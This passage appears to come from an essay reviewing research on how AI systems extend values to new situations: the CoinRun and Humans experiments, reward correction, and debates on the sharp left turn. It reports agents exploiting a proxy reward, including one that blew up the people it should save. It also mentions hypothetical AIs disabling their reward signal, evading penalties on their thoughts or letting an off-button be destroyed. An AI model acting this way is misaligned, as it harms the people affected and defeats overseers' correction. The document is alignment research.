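The researchers also left out a more important comparison, with an agent trained on the same levels as the ACE agent, for the same time, but with "go right" as its reward. The standard agent had no practice on levels with randomly placed coins, so some of the ACE agent's advantage could come from the extra practice. Practice with a "go right" reward would hardly teach an agent to turn back for a coin, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Chance in the choice of test levels is a smaller concern, because with 50,000 levels the sampling error is only a few tenths of a point.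 Repeating the training might change the scores by more than that.

In another example, the new reward changed how the agent handled danger. The standard agent stayed on the left of the level, away from monsters it would have had to pass to reach the end. The ACE agent went straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters could get near. The researchers offer the two levels as illustrations and do not count how often such behaviour occurred.

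Outsiders could not repeat the paper's experiment, because ACE was proprietary. Daniels and colleagues later published an algorithm under the same name, but tested it on classification tasks, not on CoinRun.

The experiment also did not test detection, because the researchers decided when the agent should stop relying on its old reward and start looking for alternatives. They could also let it explore safely, since a wasted run in a video game does no harm. A police AI could not arrest 50 transplant surgeons to find out which features of death no longer occur together, so it would have to learn from observations alone.

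A designer who can give correct rewards on the new levels can add some of those levels to the training set, as Langosco and colleagues did. ACE is useful when the new situations are available but their rewards are not.

### A reward that followed the score bar

In CoinRun, an agent can often satisfy both candidate rewards. In Armstrong's game Humans, however, an agent maximises the proxy reward by killing the people it is supposed to save. The people enter from the left, fleeing danger, and have to leave on the right. Obstacles block their way, and they soon die if they can't get out.

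The player has two commands. "Drill" makes the person furthest to the right cut through the obstacle in front of them. "Explode" blows that person up, which clears some obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. The intended reward is the number of people who escape, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each escape. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face appears to remind human players that they are playing badly.

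A person recorded several rounds of good play, using the drill. A network then learned to recognise when someone escaped, from the ten frames on either side. It was almost perfect on recordings it was not trained on, but it had mostly learned to recognise a growing yellow bar. When Armstrong edited the images so that the bar grew and nobody escaped, the network detected a reward much more often than when someone escaped and the bar stayed still.

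This made no difference in good play, where the bar grew whenever someone escaped. But the frowning face, which was meant to discourage explosions, covered the bar with a large patch of yellow, and the network gave it a higher score than a real escape. So an agent trained on this learned reward blew people up one after another.

To detect the error, Armstrong compared the moments that the learned reward scored highly in the agent's play with the rewarded moments in the human recordings. The comparison used roughly 400 images of each kind from levels 0 to 9 and another 400 of each from levels 10 to 19. A classifier learned to tell the agent's moments from the recorded ones in its first pass through the data, but took longer to tell the two groups of levels apart. The agent's moments therefore differed from the recorded ones more than the two groups of levels differed from each other.

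This test checks only highly rewarded moments, so it avoids many of the false alarms that irrelevant novelty causes in ordinary OOD detectors. A strangely shaped obstacle would trigger it only if the obstacle appeared when the agent earned rewards, but a purple sky on every new level would still trigger it. Armstrong acknowledges that an irrelevant change in the data could cause an alarm, as could a clever new way of earning the intended reward.

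The test also requires examples of what the agent does when it maximises the learned reward. In Humans, the agent had to learn to blow people up before there were any explosions to run the classifier on. Outside a game, designers would need to train the agent in a simulation accurate enough to allow the same errors.

### Correcting the reward without help

At this stage the agent could have shown a person both kinds of moment and asked whether both deserved a high reward. Armstrong instead retrained the network without human feedback, using the original recordings and adding the agent's highly rewarded moments as examples of low reward. This produced a second candidate reward, the one the agent should have if the first was wrong. The method resembles D-BAT, with the agent's own successes as the new data.

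An agent trained on the corrected reward pressed "drill" constantly, which is close to the best strategy in this game. A classifier could not easily distinguish its highly rewarded moments from those in the recordings. This was some evidence for the corrected reward, but not proof. If the first agent had found a better way to save people, relabelling its successes as failures would have taught the next agent to avoid that method.

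Armstrong therefore also tested cautious mixtures of the two rewards. As an invented example, suppose both rewards are on a common scale on which the best policy scores 1. Blowing everyone up scores 1 under the first reward and 0 under the corrected one. Saving everyone scores 0.1 under the first reward, because the bar is much smaller than the face, and 1 under the corrected one. The middle columns of the table use these invented scores, and the last column shows what happened in Armstrong's game.

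| How the agent combined the rewards | Saving people | Blowing them up | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward counts double | 0.70 | 0.33 | Nearly as good as the best mixtures |
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | In between, and unstable |
| First reward counts double | 0.40 | 0.67 | Disastrous |
| Worst case of the two | 0.10 | 0 | Saved people in almost every case |

With equal weights, the two strategies have similar scores, so small differences in training could decide which one an agent learns. This would explain why Armstrong's results varied so much between runs. Planning for the worst case avoids the problem because an explosion scores well under only one reward, while an escape scores at least fairly well under both. Armstrong tried taking the worst case at every moment and taking it over the whole game, and both versions worked.

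The average worked reasonably well in CoinRun because the agent could still get the coin after going to the end. In Humans, an average could favour either strategy because nobody can save a person after blowing them up. The worst-case agent had an acceptable action only because the first reward gave something for escapes. Otherwise, every strategy would have scored zero in the worst case.

### What the correction left in place

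A reader who copied Armstrong's code found that the corrected reward still depended on the score bar. The network gave edited images in which the bar grew but nobody escaped a score of 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 afterwards. Its score stayed near zero for edited images in which someone escaped but the bar did not move.

More examples of the same kind didn't help. The reader varied the number of explosions and faces labelled as low reward from zero to 720, the number Armstrong had used, and the pattern stayed the same. The network learned from the extra examples that a frowning face was bad, but not that an escape was good.

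The reader attributes this to all the examples coming from the game itself, where nobody ever escapes without the bar growing. Labelling bad outcomes can remove one way of exploiting the reward, but in this game it doesn't train the network to respond to the people. So the corrected reward was a better proxy that happened to produce good play. If the score bar stopped working, an agent using this reward would get almost no reward for saving anyone. If the agent found a new way to make the bar grow, it might exploit that instead.

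Positive examples worked better. The reader redrew real escapes with the bar frozen and labelled them as rewarding. As few as 40 of these images raised the score for a frozen-bar escape above zero. The score for the bar alone also fell, from 0.516 to 0.191, although nobody had labelled such an image as unrewarding. This is plausibly because the network could no longer recognise every rewarded example by its bar, so it had to learn something about the escaping person. The reader measured these changes on levels kept out of training.

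But someone had to know that the bar was the problem before freezing it. ACE would not have learned this from more ordinary play, because its unlabelled examples would contain no escapes with a frozen bar, so the mix rate for those two features would be zero. A method such as ReQueST, which generates situations for a person to label, is better suited to the problem, but it could help only if its generative model could generate a frozen bar.

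### How much of the process has been combined?

The two experiments automated different parts of the process.

| Step | CoinRun | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a relevant change | The researchers decided when to look | A classifier compared highly rewarded moments |
| Producing candidates | ACE trained two rewards | The network relabelled the agent's own successes |
| Dealing with the ambiguity | The agent averaged, or a person chose | The agent used a mixture that Armstrong specified |

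A natural next experiment would combine CoinRun's question with the detection step from Humans. In Humans, a person who saw a frowning face beside an escape could have rejected the face with one answer. But that answer would not have revealed the network's dependence on the score bar, because the picture of the escape would also have included a growing bar. The person would have approved the picture because of the escape, not the bar.

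DivDis, ReQueST and risk-averse active inverse reward design also combine two or three steps each, though no agent has to act in the DivDis experiments.

In August 2026, a full combination was still a goal for Armstrong's own programme. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) divides value extrapolation (there called "value generalisation") into three components. An AI must recognise that it is off-distribution in a way that matters to its values, establish which features to use there, and reach a good decision. It should then repeat the process to criticise and improve that decision, with outside feedback as one source of correction. Armstrong plans to solve each component on toy problems and public benchmarks, then combine them in one learning model.

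Armstrong treats the idea that these problems belong together as a judgement call. The project could succeed quickly, or it could split into problems with little in common. The two games give the idea some support, because the output of one step was useful in the next. ACE's candidates supplied the images for the person to choose between, and the events the classifier flagged in Humans became training data for the corrected reward. But the games are simple enough that a few images can show what went wrong, and their designers always knew the right answer.

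Harder tests will also need to control for what a system has already learned. ACE separated tanks from darkness in pictures where all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days. Armstrong points out that a well-trained image model could probably do this just because it had seen enough tanks and forests, so the test pictures would fall within its training distribution. A large pretrained model might likewise go for the coin in CoinRun because it has learned what coins are for in platform games. That would be useful in CoinRun, but it would give little evidence of how the model would extend a concept to a case nobody had described.

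## Is there a right extrapolation to find?

A case that nobody has described may have no right answer for an agent to find. Benchmarks can't test for this, because their designers chose the answers in advance. The ACE agent's score in CoinRun is meaningful only because the researchers had decided that the coin was the goal, and researchers can score classifiers on HappyFaces because each face either smiles or doesn't. Nobody has a correct answer to score an agent against in the case of a patient whose dead brain a surgeon could repair.

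### Badly conveyed preferences and missing ones

In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for raising the underside of the red block, so it turned the block over. Armstrong cites this as a case where people can see the error at once. They have a preference and only failed to describe it in enough detail, so a few more examples or one more question would fix the reward.

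In other cases, such as the repairable brain, the preference itself is undefined. Any question will still get an answer, but Armstrong stresses that collecting more feedback isn't enough and that the AI needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

The concept of happiness could produce both problems. At present, smiles, pleasant feelings, certain hormones and people's reports of being happy mostly occur together. On AXRP, Armstrong described an AI that learns from videos of happy people and concludes that it should fill the universe with such videos. That reading fits the training data perfectly, but everyone knows it is wrong. Armstrong also expects an AI with a good model of the world to find the intended reading fairly easily, because the videos match real people's happiness far better than they match stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. A brain implant that gave people constant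 pleasure while they believed their lives were going badly would be a harder case, because many people have never had to decide whether by happiness they meant feeling pleasure or believing that their lives are going well.

The concept of honour, which Shah used as an example when summarising Armstrong's work, has already split into parts. A gentleman's honour once covered keeping promises, courage, rank, reputation and a readiness to fight over an insult. An AI that had learned to protect honour would now have to choose among these, and most people who admire promise-keeping don't want to bring back duels. The concept of gender is now splitting too. Anatomy, legal status, social role and a person's own sense of being a man or a woman used to coincide often enough that people seldom had to say which one they meant. Hospitals, sports bodies and prisons now have to specify one, and they may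 have reason to choose differently. An AI that asked about gender would get plenty of feedback, but much of it would come from people with firm and conflicting views, so the AI would have to settle a dispute as well as discover a preference.

One reader of Armstrong's first post on splintering suggested that people tend to feel surprised when their model of the world changes, and torn when their values splinter. An AI could treat hesitation as a hint that a preference is undefined, though people can also feel sure about cases they haven't thought through.

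Scientific concepts break down too, but scientists can drop the ones that stop being useful. Armstrong notes that scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. An AI told to prevent human suffering can't discard "suffering" just because the concept is missing from its new physics. Unlimited observation and computing power would settle the physics, but the AI would still have to make a moral choice about what now counts as suffering.

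### What made votes for women a good extension?

One of Armstrong's favourite examples of successful extrapolation runs from the claim in the 1776 US Declaration of Independence that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Armstrong admits that the result may contradict what its writers wrote and intended, but sees a fairly straight line from the Declaration to women's suffrage. In 1848 campaigners at Seneca Falls, New York, rewrote the sentence to say that all men and women are created equal. In 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned denying anyone the vote because of sex.

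Armstrong's formalism doesn't explain why this counts as a success. A refactoring has to return the old score wherever the old model applied. The old model already applied to women in 1776, and under it they could not vote. The campaigners overturned that judgement, whereas an AI that preserved every judgement of 1776 would still stop women from voting.

Approval by later generations is weak evidence that an extension was right, because the extension can shape the people who judge it. If the principle had narrowed to cover only landowners, people brought up under the narrower version might have approved of it. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that judging whether a concept has been extended "well" depends on our values, and that we have to extrapolate that judgement too.

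The campaigners' reasons are better evidence. The Declaration bases government on the consent of the governed, and that argument doesn't depend on sex. On this view, the extension succeeded because the campaigners followed the founders' reasoning further than the founders had. But someone still has to decide which of the founders' commitments were principles and which were prejudices, because the founders' behaviour fits both valuing everyone's equality but reasoning badly about women and valuing equality only among men and reasoning well.

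### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem shows how general this problem is. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

Every such pair has a negated twin. Define a new planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

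(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The twin wants the opposite of what the person wants and makes the opposite mistakes, so it behaves in exactly the same way.

Suppose Ruth chooses salad over cake at 80% of her lunches. The first two explanations below use a common model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βR), where R is how much she likes it. If β is negative, she tends to pick what she likes less.

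| Explanation | Salad reward | Cake reward | β | Predicted share of salad | What an AI serving this reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth likes salad and usually chooses well | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | Salad |
| Ruth dislikes salad and usually chooses badly | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | 80% | Cake |
| Ruth has no preference and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | none | 80% | Either |

Watching more lunches won't help, since the explanations agree about every lunch. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the algorithm assumes it knows the planner and a second environment can often narrow down the reward. Here the two explanations make the same predictions in all environments. Ruth's testimony doesn't help either. If she says she likes salad, that is another piece of behaviour, and the second explanation can treat it as another mistake.

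A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't rescue the inference. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair (p, R) is enough to compute the policy, so K(π) can't exceed K(p, R) by more than a constant. The habit explanation needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward, which adds another constant. Therefore

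K(habit) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c doesn't depend on the person. The true explanation can't be simpler than the habit by more than this fixed amount, which is probably tiny beside a full description of human behaviour. The negated twin costs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true pair to be more complicated than the habit, because it also has to specify where Ruth's wishes end and her errors begin, and predicting her lunches doesn't require that.

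Preferring simple rules can also give the wrong answer in an ordinary factory. One reader imagined that the manager of the rube and blegg plant keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The exception in "Sort every rube except that one" looks like the contrived exceptions that Armstrong's formalism excludes, but the manager wants it.

In practice, hardly anyone would wonder whether Ruth secretly hates salad, because we assume that people mostly eat what they like and mean what they say. Armstrong said on AXRP that people's statements become evidence about their values once we make some assumptions about how the two are related. Designers may add such assumptions without noticing. For example, a programmer might tell a filter that articles in list form are probably clickbait. Clickbait is something that attracts people's attention when that isn't good for them, so the rule includes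 a judgement about what is good for them, though the programmer may think of it as a fact about articles.

Language models learn many of these assumptions from text, which makes the theorem less of a practical obstacle than it was in 2018. They are most useful where people agree about what counts as a mistake. People agree that misreading a menu is a mistake, but could reasonably disagree about whether the founders' exclusion of women was a mistake or reflected their values.

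### Aiming for a reasonable extension

Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human values for an AI to discover. If there were, some alignment method would have to work in theory, and if alignment required one and there were none, every method would have to fail. Armstrong accepts neither conclusion. Armstrong describes a change of aim from aligning AI with idealised human values, as in coherent extrapolated volition, to having an AI construct reasonable extensions of the values people have. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts, and their opponents can both accept this as a working method, because neither side has a complete moral system that a programmer could implement.

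Many different extensions could be reasonable. Nobody knows the exact value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives, but Armstrong points out that most people's answers wouldn't lead to a world without art or a world without people. The result can also depend a lot on how we extend our values. People's instincts about fairness are strong but inconsistent, and can favour almost any behaviour depending on how someone tells the story. Lawmakers distilled these instincts into legal equality, a simple rule that permits a lot of inequality. Armstrong suspects that if we discarded that rule and built a new one from the same instincts, we might get something quite different.

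Extending human rights has been fairly easy because the line between humans and other animals happens to be clear. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, the concept of human rights would have been much harder to apply. Armstrong suggests that people can sometimes avoid such problems by not creating borderline cases.

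An AI could have a similar caution built into its reward. Armstrong's example is an AI trained to tell happy people from sad ones, which then replaces people with cheerful humanoid robots. Everyone in the training data was human, so the training gave it no reason to keep them human. One remedy is to maximise

R(e) + α log Q(e),

where Q(e) is the probability of situation e according to the model of the training environment, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, a world that had a one-in-a-billion chance in training loses about 21 points. The trouble is that tomorrow's date also had no chance of appearing in training, so designers have to exempt the features that they are willing to let change. In 1776 they might not have exempted the sex of voters.

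### Is value extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient?

Armstrong and Gorman argued that value extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Shah disagreed, arguing that a well-motivated AI could ask people instead. Armstrong restated the case in 2026. People define goals such as "save lives" or "increase happiness" using features of some model of the world, but nobody can define those features rigorously for every possible future, including futures with uploaded minds or human-machine hybrids. An AI that optimises hard will look for unusual ways to score highly, and these are likely to be where the stated and intended goals differ. It will therefore meet undefined cases far more often than it would by chance.

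The argument also has to show that developers can't avoid the problem by solving something simpler. Armstrong spent years looking for such shortcuts and found that the ones that work are very limited. For instance, designers can make an AI indifferent to being switched off. It won't try to stop anyone from pressing the off-button, but it won't protect the button either, and might melt it down to make something else. An AI that understood why people want an off-button would keep it working, but to do that it would have to extend the button's purpose to cases nobody listed.

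Basing decisions on uncoerced human feedback has the same difficulty, because deciding what counts as coercion involves many other values. An AI that points a gun at someone is plainly coercing them. But people would want an AI to tell them "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if that was true and the AI had neither engineered the danger nor let it develop.

In support of near-sufficiency, Armstrong argues that the better an AI generalises, the less precise its instructions need to be. For example, Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* could understand an instruction to throw the ring into Mount Doom without being told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and throw the ring into the fireplace.

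Part of this case is true almost by definition. Armstrong counts the misuse of proxies, tampering with rewards and most other known failures as failures to generalise values, so an AI that generalised perfectly would have none of them. Grouping these failures together doesn't show that one method could fix them all, and Armstrong warned in 2020 that "cure-alls cure nothing". The argument also doesn't show that alignment needs full value extrapolation. Armstrong accepts that another method combined with partial generalisation could in theory be enough, but says that the combination would amount to a full solution.

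A less ambitious proposal is for an AI to follow prevailing social norms. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, suggested that an AI would need to watch more YouTube videos to learn more complicated norms, but that designers would find it no harder to motivate the AI to follow them. Capturing one person's preferences, including their oddities, would take much more work. Norms would cover most of what an assistant does, but they are also the part of human values most likely to be missing or disputed when a technology is new.

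### Does the plan miss the hard part?

Nate Soares of MIRI objected in a 2022 LessWrong post that Armstrong's plan leaves out the central difficulty. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. During training, each update may improve both the AI's abilities and its goals. Later gains could come from the AI's own reasoning and learning, just as much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. Nothing would necessarily correct the AI's goals at that stage, and they could depart from what training selected for, as human goals did when people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for reproducing.

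Soares thinks the hard problem is making such an AI pursue any chosen concept at all. He thinks developers have basically no idea how to build an AI that would fill the universe with diamonds and keep that goal through the turn, although "diamond" is far simpler than any human value. A method for choosing between "smile" and "the word HAPPY" would help only after that problem is solved.

Armstrong replied that the aim is to make an AI's reward change whenever its model of the world does, so that gains in capability immediately bring changes in alignment. In HappyFaces, the unlabelled images represent the richer model, and finding a second classifier is the first step in updating the reward. Gorman agreed that aligning a very powerful AI isn't just a larger version of making image classifiers robust, but said researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now. Soares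 read the practical proposal as having an AI ask for labels on ambiguous data, which he thought was worth doing but did little for the main problem. Armstrong answered that asking for labels was a minor part of the method, and on AXRP called it a stopgap. He thinks most of the problem is solved once the right extrapolation is among the candidates.

That answers a different question from the one Soares raised. In Armstrong's CoinRun experiment, the researchers could train the agent on the coin reward once they had found it, because they controlled the training and the agent couldn't resist. In 2026 Armstrong drew the same distinction between an AI that knows which course people would think best and one that follows it. He proposed building explicit value generalisation into AIs early, while they are weak enough to control. His proposal accepts Soares's requirement, which the experiments so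 far don't test. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* gives Soares some support by arguing that neural networks' bias towards simplicity helps "acting smart" generalise more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". According to that argument, the main obstacle isn't that AIs misunderstand what their supervisors want.

How much the objection matters depends on whether the turn will happen, which other researchers doubted. Paul Christiano had not yet seen it recur as a reason for alignment proposals to fail. Shah thought it unlikely and said that was why his plans didn't address it. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view roughly a 20% chance of being right. Another reader thought evolution was the wrong comparison because it shaped how people learn and not their goals directly. How a person acquires values over a lifetime may be a better guide to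 how an AI will acquire them.

### Will wrong goals correct themselves?

Byrnes argued in 2025 that misgeneralised goals usually correct themselves once the reward signal covers the new case. This applies to agents that keep learning while in use, as people do. Suppose a CoinRun agent kept training with the game's real reward after the coin had moved. It would get no reward for running past the coin but would get one whenever it touched the coin by accident, so it should gradually learn to go for the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the failure.

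Byrnes makes an exception for irreversible actions. A police AI that arrests a transplant surgeon during an operation may receive a very low reward afterwards, but the patient will already have died. An AI that disabled its own reward signal would also have removed the means of correcting it.

The argument also requires a correct reward in the new case, which a learned reward model may not provide. If people's preferences are undefined, there is no correct reward to give. Armstrong assumes that our values are formally underdefined. If he is right, an AI can extend a value badly without ever receiving a disappointing result.

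A reader tested Byrnes's view with the hypothetical case of a computer program whose suffering people know about only through abstract reasoning. The reader doubted that this would trigger anyone's innate sense of reward. Byrnes thought it would, because human social instincts respond to what a person is thinking about, and believing that a program is suffering could be enough. Making an AI work the same way would require basing its reward on its thoughts, which takes good tools for reading them. The reader was more optimistic about AI with such tools, but worried that it might learn to think in ways that avoided penalties on its thoughts.

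### Do language models change the answer?

Some people now think the original problem is largely solved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It accepts that training may produce strange drives that become dangerous in new situations, but argues that this is less worrying than Soares and Yudkowsky think, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

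The progress is real, but it mostly concerns preferences that people already have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) questions whether AI can be aligned with human values at all. It argues that general-purpose models have too many possible uses to list, so developers can't achieve full alignment by working through them.

Armstrong himself doubts how well language models choose the concepts that apply to a case. Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong described the scene to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models as Diogenes gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model recognised the allusion and recommended using a chicken instead, but insisted that the fellow was human. One reader objected that anyone watching Diogenes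 would see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. Armstrong conceded that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this problem, but expected it to fail on others.

Another reader argued that language models copy their values from human writing, so those values should generalise about as widely as people's own unless later training damages them. In a situation that no society has faced, such a model would become uncertain, as people would. Uncertainty seems right when the relevant preference doesn't yet exist. The model could describe the status of a patient with a repairable brain as an open question and set out the considerations on each side, but people would still have to decide what that status is.
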